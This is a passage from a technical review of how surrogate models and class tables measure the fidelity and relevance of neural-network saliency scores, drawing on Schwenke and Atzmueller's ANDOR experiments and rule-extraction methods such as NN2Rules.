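A GCR stores what is typical of a class, even if it is just as typical of the others. This matters for attention weights, which according to Schwenke and Atzmueller seem to mark important positions regardless of the class. Their penalty variants try to correct for this: whenever a score raises a cell in one class, it lowers the corresponding cell in all the others, so the highest values end up where a class is distinctive.

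One variant, called counting, first divides each score by the number of cases in its class. With two classes, it then adds twice the result to the cell for the case's own class and subtracts the result from the corresponding cell for the other class. The other variant, called entropy, uses the quantity −e log e, where e is the class's share of all cases. It divides the increase by this quantity and multiplies the decrease by it. Because the quantity is always below 1, the decrease is small compared with the increase.

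The effect on accuracy was small. When Schwenke and Atzmueller kept the best table of each type for each dataset, the ordinary GCR was 2.6 points less accurate than the well-trained networks, the counting variant was 3.2 points less accurate, and the entropy variant was 1.5 points less accurate. Both variants matched the network's outputs slightly more often than the ordinary tables did.

### What the tables can express

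A GTM adds up one contribution from each position, so it cannot represent some functions. Suppose the network computes exclusive-or, outputting "alarm" if exactly one of the two readings is high. Let D be the membership score for alarm minus the one for normal. The GTM matches the network only if D is positive for (H, L) and (L, H) and negative for (H, H) and (L, L).

The denominators are fixed for each class, so D is also a sum of one contribution per reading. D(H, L) + D(L, H) contains four contributions, one for high and one for low at each reading. D(H, H) + D(L, L) contains the same four, so the two sums are equal. Matching the network on all four inputs would require the first sum to be positive and the second negative, so no GTM can do it, however good the scores are.

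An FCAM can classify these inputs correctly because it has separate cells for combinations of symbols. Suppose each of the four inputs occurs once in training and every score is 0.5. For the input H, L, the formula uses four cells per class, two that pair a reading with itself and two that pair the readings with each other. In the alarm table, all four contain 0.5, so the membership score is 2/2 = 1. In the normal table, the two cells that pair a reading with itself also contain 0.5, because a high first reading occurs in H, H and a low second reading occurs in L, L. But the two cells that combine a high first reading with a low second one are empty, so the membership score is only 1/2. The same calculation gives the right class for the other three inputs. Since all the scores are equal, the correct classification depends entirely on which pairs occur in each class.

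With more inputs, exclusive-or becomes difficult for the FCAM too. Schwenke and Atzmueller write that a simple explanation of an exclusive-or of n inputs needs scores of order n, meaning scores for groups of n inputs. This is true if the output depends on whether the number of high readings is odd. But they define exclusive-or as exactly one input being true, and for this definition pairs are enough in principle. If each high reading has a weight of 1 and each pair of high readings a weight of −2, the total is 1 for exactly one high reading and 0 or less for any other number. An FCAM could represent these weights, but averaging saliency scores may not produce them, because it does not search for the weights that classify best.

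The choice of table can change fidelity even if the scores stay the same. Integrated Gradients gives one score per input, so its FCAM contains only copied scores. In Schwenke and Atzmueller's tests on small logical datasets, Integrated Gradients had an average fidelity of 50.1% with a GTM and 63.4% with an FCAM.

### The counting task

Schwenke and Atzmueller also looked for tasks on which the GCR fails. In one, each input is a sequence of ten 0s and 1s, and its class is the number of 1s. They used 30% of the 1,024 possible sequences for training, 20% for validation and 50% for testing. The transformer was more than 98% accurate, while the GCR reached only 31%. With all 1,024 sequences in the training set, the GCR's accuracy fell to 25%. These figures measure accuracy against the true count, but the transformer was almost always right, so the GCR's fidelity must have been nearly as low.

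Even a perfect saliency method could lead to this result. Every position matters equally for counting, so such a method might well give all positions the same score. Suppose a GTM sums equal scores over all 1,024 sequences. Among the sequences with five 1s, each position contains a 1 exactly as often as a 0, so its two cells have the same value. Every possible sequence therefore reaches the largest sum for class five and gets a membership score of 1, which no other class can exceed. The table then assigns every sequence to class five, apart from ties for the sequences of all 0s and all 1s. This is correct for 252 of the 1,024 sequences, or 24.6%, which agrees with the reported 25%.

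A simpler version of the task has only two classes, "four or fewer" and "five or more". The GCR reached 89.06% accuracy with the original split and 79.49% with all sequences in training. Equal scores also explain the second figure. An FCAM that sums them gives a sequence with exactly four 1s a membership score of 0.693 for "five or more" and 0.688 for "four or fewer", so it misclassifies all 210 such sequences. It gets the other 814 right, an accuracy of 79.49%. The margin is so narrow that uneven frequencies in a partial training set could lead the GCR to classify some of these sequences correctly, which may be why it did better with less data.

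Even the simplest table can solve the two-class task, unlike exclusive-or. Giving each 1 a weight of 1 and comparing the total with 4.5 solves it exactly, and a GTM can represent this rule. A GTM that sums equal scores classifies all 1,024 sequences correctly, although its margin for those with four 1s is only 0.001. The errors therefore probably come from how the cells are filled and normalised. Low fidelity on such a task would not show that the saliency method had failed to find the relevant inputs.

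Schwenke and Atzmueller instead suggest that the failures occur because the classes are too similar, the information is not tied to particular positions, and the training data leave large gaps. Gaps cannot explain the lowest accuracy, which occurred when the training data included all sequences. The similarity of the classes clearly matters, but it does not completely prevent the GCR from telling them apart. When they used only sequences with four or five 1s, the GCR's accuracy was 63.42% at best, compared with 54.5% for always answering "five". They also report that a person can tell the counting classes apart by looking at the tables, and they propose a different classification step, or swapping the roles of symbols and positions, as possible remedies.

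## How fidelity is calculated and what moves the number

The fidelity figures for rule lists and class tables are hard to compare because researchers use different formulas, test on different cases and select their results to different degrees. Each choice can change the figure by several points even if the saliency scores stay the same.

### Three formulas

The simplest formula counts agreements. Schwenke and Atzmueller define the fidelity of a surrogate S to a network M on n cases as

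fidelity = (1/n) Σ eq(M(x), S(x)),

where eq is 1 if the two outputs are the same and 0 otherwise. This is the percentage that Craven and Shavlik reported for their decision trees in 1995, and later papers on rule extraction still use it.

Sushil and colleagues use the F-score instead. In terms of counts, the F-score for class c is

F_c = 2a_c / (s_c + m_c),

where s_c is the number of cases the surrogate assigns to the class, m_c is the number the network assigns to it, and a_c is the number they both assign to it. Cases that both models leave out of the class do not enter the formula. The macro-averaged F-score is the plain mean over the classes, so a class with 50 cases counts as much as one with 5,000.

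If the output is a quantity, exact agreement is too rare to count. Eshbaugh therefore uses

R² = 1 − (mean of (f(x) − g(x))²) / (variance of f(x)),

where f is the network and g the surrogate. A perfect surrogate scores 1, one that always outputs the network's average scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0.

For local surrogates, a weighted R² gives more influence to cases close to the one being explained. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) reports both R² and weighted R². Its surrogates predict how a model's recognition of features in eye images, such as blood vessels, changes when parts of the image change. Of the two models tested, the one that the surrogates imitated better had an R² of 0.8503 and a weighted R² of 0.8465, but the other did better on a separate test of faithfulness for blood vessels.

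All these formulas measure accuracy if the true labels replace the network's outputs. *Interpreting Deep Learning Model Using Rule-based Method* (Wang, Wang and Tang, 2020) calls the surrogate's match with the labels "predictivity" and its match with the network "fidelity". It reports each as a share of agreeing outputs and as an F-score, on both training and test data, giving eight numbers per surrogate.

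### One rule list, three figures

The newsgroup rules show how much the formulas' results can differ. Next to each rule, Sushil and colleagues print how many messages it covers and how many of those the network assigned to the class the rule predicts. They report F-scores, precision and recall, and the other figures below are recalculated from these counts.

The 15 rules for electronics cover 298 messages, and the network classified 264 of them as electronics. The final "others" clause covers the remaining 1,281 messages, and the network assigned 1,134 of them to other topics. The list therefore disagrees with the network on 34 + 147 = 181 of 1,579 messages. The network assigned 264 + 147 = 411 messages to electronics. The three formulas give:

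- share of agreeing outputs: (264 + 1,134) / 1,579 = 88.5%
- F-score for electronics: 2 × 264 / (298 + 411) = 0.745
- R², counting electronics as 1 and everything else as 0: 1 − 181/304 = 0.40

The 304 in the last line is the total squared error from always guessing the network's average output, 0.26.

A list with no rules, which always answers "others", would agree with the network on 74% of the messages. Its F-score for electronics would be 0 and its R² would be −0.35. The 15 rules therefore add less than 15 percentage points to what a constant answer achieves. The lists for the other topics add 16 to 17 points:

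| Topic | Messages the network assigns to it | Agreement of the list | Agreement of always answering "others" | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 331 | 96.0% | 79.0% | 0.896 |
| Medicine | 407 | 90.6% | 74.2% | 0.789 |
| Electronics | 411 | 88.5% | 74.0% | 0.745 |
| Cryptography | 430 | 88.7% | 72.8% | 0.745 |

The average agreement is 91%, and the average F-score is about 0.79, which the paper rounds to 0.80. Neither figure measures how well the four lists would work together as one classifier. The list for the topic the network chose recognises the message in 1,072 of 1,579 cases, or 68%. The four lists together cover at most 1,135 messages, so at least 444 match no rule. Without a default topic for these unmatched messages, a combined classifier could agree with the network on at most 68% of all messages.

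The F-score does not count correct answers on the easy "others" cases, so it is more informative here. But it depends on how common a class is. Always answering "electronics" would give an F-score of 0.41 for electronics, and if the network assigned 90% of messages to that topic, the same answer would score 0.95. Either kind of fidelity figure means little unless it is compared with the score of a constant answer.

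### The cases used for fitting and scoring

A surrogate that memorises the network's output for every training case has perfect fidelity on those cases but may fail to match the network on all others. The fidelity score can therefore depend on whether researchers measure it on the training cases or on new ones.

Sushil and colleagues appear to have learned and scored the newsgroup rules on the same test messages. They do not say so outright, but the counts in each of the four lists add up to 1,579, which fits the test set of about 1,580 messages rather than the training set of about 2,140.

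Some of the rules look specific to the messages they were built from. One rule for space requires the string "18084tm" and covers four messages, all of which the network classified as space. Rules like this raise the F-score on those messages but may never apply to another.

Schwenke and Atzmueller's time-series experiments give an idea of how large the effect can be. They compared GCR tables built from attention weights with a surrogate based on shapelets, which are short stretches of a series that are typical of one class. A random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, classified each series by its shapelets. The table gives average fidelity for the 38 training runs where the network was at least 75% accurate.

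| Surrogate | Fitted to | Fidelity on training data | Fidelity on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCR | true labels | 0.826 | 0.790 |
| GCR | network's outputs | 0.926 | 0.861 |
| Shapelets | true labels | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Shapelets | network's outputs | 0.998 | 0.847 |

When fitted to the network's outputs, the shapelet surrogate reproduces them almost perfectly on the training data, but its fidelity drops by 15 points on new series. The GCR's fidelity drops by only 6 points, which puts it slightly ahead on new series even though it trails shapelets by a wide margin on the training data.

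Schwenke and Atzmueller take the GCR's higher test fidelity and smaller variation as signs that it better approximates how the transformer works. The evidence is weak because the difference is 1.4 points, the standard deviations are 12 and 15 points, and the GCR figure comes from choosing the best table for each dataset.

### Labels or network outputs as the target

In the same table, fitting the surrogate to the network's outputs instead of the true labels raised test fidelity by about 7 points for the GCR and 8 for shapelets. A surrogate fitted to the labels has no information about the network's mistakes. If it got every label right, its fidelity would equal the network's accuracy, which averaged 84.5% in these runs. To score higher, it would have to make some of the same mistakes as the network.

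Whether a surrogate is fitted to the labels or to the network's outputs matters more for fidelity when the network is inaccurate. Across all 170 runs, the networks' average accuracy was only 62.6%. Shapelet surrogates fitted to the labels had an average test fidelity of 0.61 to 0.63, depending on the number of symbols, compared with 0.80 for those fitted to the outputs.

Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, made a similar comparison with decision trees. They trained small networks on four two-class datasets, then fitted one tree to the true labels and another to the network's outputs on the same training cases. The last column gives the second tree's fidelity on only the test cases the network got wrong.

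| Dataset | Network's accuracy | Fidelity of tree fitted to labels | Fidelity of tree fitted to outputs | The latter on the network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 85.4% | 94.1% | 94.9% | 85.5% |
| Contraception | 64.7% | 82.0% | 93.6% | 90.4% |
| Nursery admission | 98.8% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 87.5% |
| Car ratings | 96.2% | 93.1% | 95.1% | 38.5% |

The trees fitted to labels matched the network in 82% to 98% of cases, even though they had no access to it. Some of this agreement follows from accuracy alone. With two classes, two models with accuracies a and b whose mistakes are unrelated agree in a share ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of cases. This gives 74% for the income data, where the label-fitted tree was 84.3% accurate, and 53% for the contraception data, where it was 61.0% accurate. The actual figures are 20 and 29 points higher, so the tree and the network must have made many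 of the same mistakes, probably because they learned the same misleading patterns from the same data. A tree can therefore reach 94% fidelity without using the network's internals or its outputs.

The last column shows that a surrogate can have high overall fidelity and still fail to reproduce most of the network's errors. On the car data, the tree fitted to the outputs agreed with the network on 95.1% of all cases but on only 38.5% of the network's errors. Since there are only two classes, it gave the correct answer for the other 61.5%. Errors make up 3.8% of the test cases, so they have little influence on overall fidelity, but a surrogate needs to reproduce them if it is used to find out why the network makes mistakes.

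### Picking the best of many surrogates

Sushil and colleagues built many surrogates and reported the best, as did Schwenke and Atzmueller. Sushil and colleagues argue that unless a rule list matches the network as closely as possible, a strange rule could come from the learner's settings rather than the network. This is a good reason to look for the best list, but a typical run would have lower fidelity than the one reported.

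Schwenke and Atzmueller built 160 variants of the GCR for each network. No single variant was best on every dataset, so they kept the best-performing one for each. For tables fitted to the true labels, adding the variants that penalise other classes raised average test fidelity from 0.790 to 0.845. For tables fitted to the network's outputs, choosing from more variants raised it from 0.861 to 0.879.

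Part of such a gain can be luck. Suppose several surrogates all have a true fidelity of 0.80 and a researcher tests each on 100 cases. Chance typically moves a measured figure by about 0.04. If the surrogates' errors are unrelated, the best of eight will score about 0.86 on average, and the best of 50 about 0.89. Variants of one table make many of the same errors, so the effect on the GCR is probably smaller. Some of the gain may be real, since a table that emphasises frequent symbols could suit one dataset and not another. Choosing the variant on one set of cases and measuring its fidelity on another would separate the real gain from luck.

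Selecting cases has a similar effect. The GCR's membership score can serve as a measure of certainty, and Schwenke and Atzmueller recalculated the results for only the most certain cases. With tables fitted to the network's outputs and attention summed over heads and layers, the average test fidelity across all runs was 88% for all cases, 97% for the most certain fifth and 98% for the most certain tenth. The score is useful for deciding which of the surrogate's answers to rely on, but the fidelity of the surrogate as a whole is still 88%.

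### Full agreement by construction

None of these choices affects a surrogate that always gives the same output as the network. Lal and Mithal calculate the rules for such a surrogate from the network's weights. Reviews of rule extraction call this kind of method decompositional because it takes the network apart. They call methods that use only the network's outputs, such as TREPAN, pedagogical.

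Lal and Mithal illustrate their algorithm, NN2Rules, with a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe. It has two hidden units, each of which adds up weights for the tomato's colour and size and outputs the total if it is positive, or 0 otherwise:

- The first unit adds 4 for red or 1 for yellow, then 1 for small or 2 for medium or big, and subtracts 5.
- The second unit adds 3 for red or 2 for yellow, then 2 for small or 3 for medium or big, and subtracts 5.

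The network outputs "ripe" if the two results add up to at least 1. For a red tomato that is medium or big, both units output 1, so the sum is 2 and the tomato is ripe. For the other four combinations, both units output 0. The rule set is therefore "if red and medium, then ripe", "if red and big, then ripe", and "otherwise, not ripe".

In a larger network, NN2Rules lists the conditions under which each first-layer unit is active and the linear formula the unit follows under those conditions. It then combines these lists layer by layer up to the output. The resulting rules match the network on every possible input, so their fidelity is 100% on any dataset, however fidelity is calculated.

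NN2Rules needs inputs with a limited number of categories, and the networks in the experiments had only two hidden layers, with six and three units. Even so, the income network required 12,802 rules, far more than the 1,793 that would be enough to memorise every distinct high-income case in the training data. Keeping only the rules that apply to at least one training case reduced the number to 553 and fidelity to 99.2%. On the nursery data, the same pruning left fidelity at 98.5% overall but 53.1% on the cases the network misclassified.

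A surrogate built by taking a network apart can still disagree with the network if the method simplifies the pieces. Wang and colleagues round each hidden unit's output to 0 or 1 and fit a decision tree to each unit. The connected trees matched the network on 99% of test cases for one set of pregnancy-risk records, but on only 31% for a set of photographs in ten classes.

Full fidelity does not guarantee that every input in a rule matters, either. To save computation, NN2Rules goes through the inputs in a fixed order, and a rule can only use an input if it also sets a value for all earlier ones. Suppose size comes first and ripeness depends only on colour. The algorithm would then produce "small and red", "medium and red" and "big and red" instead of simply "red". All three rules are correct, but they include size, which has no effect on the output. Lal and Mithal acknowledge that the fixed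 order splits rules into longer, narrower ones.

### High fidelity without the network's advantage

In Eshbaugh's insurance example, the linear surrogate left only 8% of the variation in the network's predictions unexplained, which counts as high fidelity. But the network explained only 9 percentage points more of the variation in costs than a linear model fitted directly to the data. The surrogate predicted the true costs less accurately than that linear model, perhaps because it also reproduced the network's errors.

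Fidelity can also be low simply because a straight line cannot fit the network's curve, even when the surrogate uses every input. Eshbaugh trained another network on artificial data with a single input, x, between −4 and 4, and an output of y = x sin(x) plus noise. The network's R² was 0.98, but its linear surrogate had a fidelity of −0.01. The curve is symmetric around zero, so any slope that improves the fit on one side worsens it on the other, and the best straight line is flat.

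Eshbaugh's third experiment shows that fidelity can stay the same while the surrogate's usefulness changes. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict Californian house prices, using only areas in the middle 80% of the income range, and fitted a linear surrogate to imitate it. Eshbaugh then tested both models on the middle range and on the lowest and highest 10%, which were not in either model's training data.

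In the lowest-income areas, fidelity fell from about 0.65 to 0.29. Eshbaugh attributes this to the network behaving less linearly there. The formula may also contribute, since R² divides the error by the variance of the network's outputs. If predicted prices vary less among poor areas, the same error gives a lower score.

Fidelity was about 0.65 in both the middle range and the highest-income areas. In the middle range, the surrogate's typical error against the true prices was 0.199 higher than the network's, but in the highest-income areas it was 0.086 lower. The surrogate became the better predictor because the network was much less accurate outside the range it was trained on, where its error rose from 0.519 to 0.927.

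## Fidelity compared with known relevance on logical datasets

Checking whether fidelity corresponds to relevance requires a task whose relevant inputs are known in advance, so Schwenke and Atzmueller trained networks on small logical formulas in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*. They calculated saliency scores with 14 methods and built GCRs from the scores. They measured how often each GCR matched its network, and how often the scores ranked a relevant input below one that never affects the output.

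### What the argument for weights supports

The argument for testing saliency scores with a surrogate is that scores which measure importance must work as weights in some classifier. If they work in none, Schwenke and Atzmueller consider the scores ambiguous and their trustworthiness questionable.

Scores that measure relevance should make classification possible, but other scores may also make it possible for a different reason. High fidelity may therefore be necessary for scores to measure relevance, but it is not enough to show that they do.

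Even as a necessary sign, fidelity depends on the surrogate. The argument is that some suitable method exists, but an experiment tests only one, which may itself be at fault. Schwenke and Atzmueller accept that the GCR is only one of many possible methods, and that an evaluation can favour saliency methods whose structure resembles its own.

The surrogate also has to be simple, because it receives the inputs as well as the scores. A flexible enough model could learn the classes from the inputs alone, so any scores would pass the test. The GCR is somewhat vulnerable to this problem. In the temperature example, a table that summed equal scores still matched the network in seven of eight cases.

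### The ANDOR datasets

Each dataset in Schwenke and Atzmueller's ANDOR collection follows a logical formula, usually with two layers. In the first layer, an AND gate is true if all its inputs are true, an OR gate if at least one is, and an exclusive-or gate if exactly one is. A top gate of one of these three types combines the results into a true or false output, which the network has to predict. The datasets also include baseline inputs, which the formula ignores, to show what score an irrelevant input receives.

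In one example formula, a top AND gate combines the outputs of an AND gate, an OR gate and an exclusive-or gate. Each of these three gates has two inputs, and there are also two baseline inputs. If the gates receive (1, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 0) respectively, all three are true and so is the output. Proving that the output is true requires both inputs of the lower AND gate, the 1 in the OR gate and both inputs of the exclusive-or gate. The 0 in the OR gate and the baseline inputs are irrelevant. If one input of the lower AND gate changes to 0, the output becomes false, and that 0 alone is enough to prove it.

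If both inputs of that AND gate are 0, either one is enough to make the output 0, so they are redundant. Schwenke and Atzmueller expect a saliency method to mark at least one of them. When several inputs determine the output only together, they are complementary, and the method has to mark them all.

There are seven settings:

| Setting | Gates below the top gate | Values per input |
|---|---|---|
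| Two inputs, binary | one AND, one OR, one exclusive-or | 2 |
| Two inputs, quaternary | one AND, one OR, one exclusive-or | 4 |
| Three inputs, binary | one AND, one OR, one exclusive-or | 2 |
| Double gate (three settings) | two AND, two OR or two exclusive-or | 2 |
| Single gate | none, since the top gate takes four inputs directly | 2 |

Each setting occurs with each of the three top gates, which makes 21 datasets. The first three settings come from *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, in which Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024) tested 12 saliency methods and found that baseline inputs often received high scores.

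### Why relevance is known

A network that correctly classifies every combination of input values computes the same function as the formula, so changing a baseline input never changes the network's predicted class, whatever happens inside the network. To get such networks, Schwenke and Atzmueller generated all possible combinations and repeated cases of the rarer class in the training data until both classes were equally common.

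A formula that describes the data does not necessarily describe a network trained on them. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the inputs responsible for the true label from those that influence the model's prediction, which may include misleading inputs. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for saliency methods, goes further and argues that relevance derived from artificial data is trustworthy only with handcrafted models, because different models can fit the same data equally well.

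Perfect accuracy on all input combinations closes most of this gap. If two networks classify every combination correctly, the same input changes alter the class in both, even if the networks compute it differently.

However, most saliency methods use the network's numerical output or internal values rather than its class. A baseline input might move the probability of "true" from 0.98 to 0.95 without changing the class, and a method that gave it a small score would be describing the network correctly. Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge this limitation, since even a network with 100% accuracy has some numerical error, but they still expect the relevant inputs to score highest. The problem seems to occur in their data, where the scores of baseline inputs often correlated with those of other inputs, although the inputs themselves are independent.

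The accuracy requirement also does not ensure that a network classifies every input combination correctly. The main results come from networks that were right about every case in a separate test set, but for the binary datasets with one two-input gate of each type, that set contained only a tenth of the 256 combinations, about 26.

### Networks and saliency methods

Half of the networks were convolutional, which slide small filters along the input, and half were two-layer transformers. Four configurations of each type, 21 datasets and two ways of dividing the data gave 336 experiments, each with five-fold cross-validation. Schwenke and Atzmueller trained 404,880 networks in total, so many because they also retrained networks on masked inputs for each saliency method to test whether the masks themselves reveal the class. About 75% of the original networks reached 100% accuracy.

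Nine of the 14 saliency methods ran on both transformers and convolutional networks. They include Integrated Gradients; Feature Permutation, which shuffles an input's values between cases; and GradCAM, which uses gradients to weight the activations of an inner layer. KernelSHAP and SHAP-IQ, also among the nine, estimate Shapley values, and SHAP-IQ can estimate them for pairs of inputs too. Attention and three related methods ran only on transformers, and Deconvolution ran only on convolutional networks.

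### What to do with negative scores

Some methods produce negative scores, and it is not obvious what these mean for relevance. An input with a score of −0.5 may speak against the network's class, in which case it is not part of the reason for that class. But the size of the score may also indicate that the input matters. Schwenke and Atzmueller tried three treatments:

- keeping the score as it is, so that −0.5 ranks below an irrelevant input with a score of 0.1
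- setting all negative scores to 0
- taking the absolute value, so that −0.5 becomes 0.5 and ranks above the irrelevant input

For each method, the paper used the treatment of negative scores that missed the least of the needed information. Absolute values worked best for Integrated Gradients, Deconvolution and Guided GradCAM, a variant of GradCAM. Setting negative scores to 0 worked best for KernelSHAP, Feature Permutation, DeepLift and LRP-Full, the standard form of relevance propagation. The other seven methods did best with unchanged scores. The paper suggests that networks learn mainly from positive examples and so give less reliable evidence against a class, which could explain why ignoring negative scores helped KernelSHAP and Feature Permutation.

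This choice affects the later comparison with fidelity, because the treatment that gives a method its best result on missed information might not give the surrogate with the highest fidelity. Taking absolute values, for instance, removes the distinction between evidence for a class and evidence against it, which a class table could have used.

### Two measures of missed information

Needed Information below Baseline (NIB) is the share of cases in which any input needed for the output fails to score above the highest-scoring baseline input. If several inputs are redundant, only one of them has to score above it. Read literally, the formal definition counts a miss whenever any of the redundant inputs does not, but this would contradict the assumption that a method only has to mark one.

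General Information below Baseline (GIB) counts inputs rather than cases. It is the share of all relevant inputs, including redundant ones, that score below the highest-scoring baseline input.

Suppose in the example with gate inputs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 0), the AND inputs score 0.9 and 0.8, the 1 in the OR gate scores 0.2, the exclusive-or inputs score 0.6 and 0.5, and the two baseline inputs score 0.3 and 0.1. The OR input is necessary but scores below the higher baseline score of 0.3, so the whole case counts as a miss for NIB. For GIB, one of the five relevant inputs, or 20%, falls below the baseline.

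Both measures have a balanced version, which averages the results for the two classes. This matters because one class is often rare. For example, a four-input AND gate is true for only one of its 16 input combinations, so a method could fail on every true case and hardly raise the plain average.

GIB and NIB can be compared with the values that random scores would give. With two baseline inputs, a random score falls below the higher baseline score two thirds of the time, so GIB would be 67%. NIB depends on how many inputs it takes to determine the output. If a four-input AND gate is true, all four inputs must score above both baseline inputs, which happens by chance in only one case out of 15, so NIB is 93%. If all four inputs are 0, only one of them must score above both baselines, which happens two thirds of the time, so NIB is 33%.

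Schwenke and Atzmueller report that many methods do worse with complementary than with redundant information, and that the difference is smaller for GIB. Random scores would show the same pattern, since marking one of several inputs is easier than marking all of them. GradCAM and its variant GradCAM++ are more informative exceptions because they did worse with redundant information.

### Fidelity and misses for 14 methods

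The table gives averages over all datasets, in percent, for networks with 100% test accuracy. The GCRs use relative averages. Schwenke and Atzmueller label the GCR figures "Acc." for accuracy, which is practically the same as fidelity here because the networks classified every test case correctly.

| Saliency method | Network type | FCAM fidelity | GTM fidelity | Balanced NIB | Balanced GIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
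| Attention | transformer | 76.48 | 60.02 | 48.07 | 42.55 |
| GradCAM | both | 74.62 | 66.96 | 46.48 | 38.94 |
| LRP-Rollout | transformer | 70.48 | 68.37 | 34.80 | 29.31 |
| LRP-Transformer | transformer | 69.24 | 69.17 | 35.92 | 29.46 |
| GradCAM++ | both | 67.28 | 61.39 | 50.36 | 42.32 |
| KernelSHAP | both | 67.00 | 51.09 | 45.16 | 35.79 |
| LRP-Full | both | 66.17 | 55.70 | 46.03 | 39.25 |
| Feature Permutation | both | 64.04 | 58.21 | 35.14 | 27.61 |
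| Integrated Gradients | both | 63.36 | 50.07 | 26.37 | 21.52 |
| DeepLift | both | 62.25 | 57.97 | 32.22 | 26.10 |
| SHAP-IQ | both | 60.53 | 52.89 | 51.92 | 35.38 |
| LRP-Transformer CLS | transformer | 60.35 | 57.93 | 53.00 | 43.86 |
| Guided GradCAM | both | 58.66 | 49.50 | 27.62 | 22.11 |
| Deconvolution | convolutional | 58.06 | 50.01 | 31.93 | 25.09 |

Every method beats random scores on GIB, but none comes close to marking all the relevant inputs. Attention has the highest FCAM fidelity, although its scores miss something necessary in 48% of cases. Integrated Gradients has the fewest misses but ranks ninth in fidelity. The two methods with the lowest fidelity, Guided GradCAM and Deconvolution, have the second and third lowest NIB.

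Attention is an imperfect example because it ran only on transformers and its two figures come from different versions of the scores. The FCAM uses the full matrix of pairs, while NIB needs one score per input, which Schwenke and Atzmueller obtained by taking the maximum of each row. They suspect this loses information. GradCAM has neither problem, since it ran on both network types and gives one score per input. Its fidelity is 11 points higher than that of Integrated Gradients, but its NIB is also 20 points higher.

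The rank correlation between FCAM fidelity and NIB is +0.29 across the 14 methods. It would be negative if fidelity were a good guide to relevance, because methods with higher fidelity would then have a lower NIB. The correlation is +0.37 with GTM instead of FCAM fidelity, and +0.46 with GIB instead of NIB. For the nine methods that ran on both network types, the correlation between FCAM fidelity and NIB is +0.43.

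With so few methods, none of these correlations is reliably different from zero, and averaging over 21 datasets could hide a different relationship within a single dataset. The figures do not establish that higher fidelity goes with more misses, but they give no sign that it goes with fewer. A method can still do fairly well on both fidelity and misses, as LRP-Rollout and LRP-Transformer do.

### Height and difference

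Schwenke and Atzmueller attribute the mismatch to how a GCR uses scores. A GCR depends on the differences between the scores of the alternative values at a position, whereas NIB and GIB test whether a relevant input scores higher than an irrelevant one.

Suppose a baseline input scores 0.9 for every value and class, while a relevant input in one class scores 0.5 on average when it is 1 and 0.1 when it is 0. The relevant input always scores below the baseline, so NIB and GIB count it as missed. In the class table, the baseline input adds 0.9 to every total, so it does not help distinguish cases within that class. The relevant input adds 0.4 more to the total when it is 1 than when it is 0. The GCR can therefore extract the right information from scores that would mislead a person looking at a single case.

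Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge that reading the scores this way breaks their assumption that a higher score means a more relevant input. They take the high fidelity of attention and GradCAM as a sign that these scores contain class information that needs further processing before people can read it as relevance. This is plausible, but the fidelity figures don't show whether the information comes from the scores or from the inputs stored in the table.

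By contrast, Integrated Gradients ranks inputs well within a case but produces a poor global table. Schwenke and Atzmueller suspect that its scores are not comparable between cases. This could happen because the scores for a case add up to the difference between the network's output for that case and its output for the reference input. If only one input of an AND gate is 0, it may get most of this total, but if four inputs are 0, the total is split among them. A 0 at the same position would then have very different scores in the two cases, and the table would average them.

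The GCR fidelities also include the contribution of baseline inputs. Schwenke and Atzmueller built a second set of tables that excluded scores at or below the highest baseline score. With these tables, fidelity fell for some methods and held steady or rose for others.

### How perfect scores can give low fidelity

The table has no row for a perfect saliency method, but such a method's GCR can be calculated for the dataset with a single four-input AND gate. Here, a perfect method scores every relevant input 1 and every other input 0. If the output is true, all four gate inputs are 1 and all are relevant. If it is false, only the gate inputs that are 0 are relevant. With these scores, NIB and GIB are both zero.

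In a GTM with relative averages, each gate position in the "true" table contains 1 for the value 1 and nothing for the value 0. In the "false" table, it contains 1 for the value 0 and 0 for the value 1. A case with k ones therefore gets a membership score of k/4 for "true" and (4 − k)/4 for "false":

| Number of ones | Combinations | Score for "true" | Score for "false" | Network's output | GTM's output |
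|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | true | true |
| 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | false | true |
| 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | false | tie |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | false | false |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | false | false |

Even if every tie is broken correctly, the GTM matches the network on only 12 of 16 combinations, or 75%. An FCAM with copied scores breaks the ties correctly but makes the same four errors, so its fidelity is also 75%. In the GCR, each 1 counts as partial evidence for "true", but an AND gate is false if any input is 0.

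The GTM does better if every input scores 1 regardless of its relevance. Every cell of the "false" table is then 1, because each value occurs in some false case, so the membership score for "false" is always 1. The score for "true" reaches 1 only if all four gate inputs are 1. The GTM therefore classifies the 15 false combinations correctly and ties on the true one. On this dataset, its fidelity is at least 94% with scores that contain no information about relevance, compared with at most 75% with perfect scores.

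The figures for the 14 methods also look low compared with always giving the more common class. That baseline would match a perfect network in 94% of cases for the four-input AND gate and in 59% for the formula that combines one two-input gate of each type under a top exclusive-or gate. Averaged over all 21 datasets, with every input combination counted once, it would match in about 77% of cases, compared with 76.48% for the best FCAM average.

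Schwenke and Atzmueller do not report this comparison. It assumes that their test sets keep the natural class proportions, which fits their remark that the classes are unbalanced, and that they did not correct fidelity for this imbalance. If both are true, the average GCR did no better than a surrogate that ignores its input. In *A Global Dataset-Specific Any-Order Minimal Expectation Baseline for Saliency Scores*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) later proposed SimpleGCR, a simple form of the GCR that sets a minimum that saliency scores should reach on a given dataset. On time series, they found current saliency methods suboptimal by this standard.

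### Results by gate type

Every method had difficulty with exclusive-or gates, both in marking the relevant inputs and in GCR fidelity. The difficulty with fidelity arises partly because a class table can represent only a limited range of functions. NIB and GIB do not involve a table, and for these Schwenke and Atzmueller point to the interactions lost when a method assigns one score per input.

KernelSHAP and SHAP-IQ had misses despite their solid mathematical basis. Their balanced NIBs were 45% and 52%, although an input that never affects the output has an exact Shapley value of 0. Schwenke and Atzmueller suspect that the network's numerical outputs are the cause, since these can change with inputs that do not change the class.

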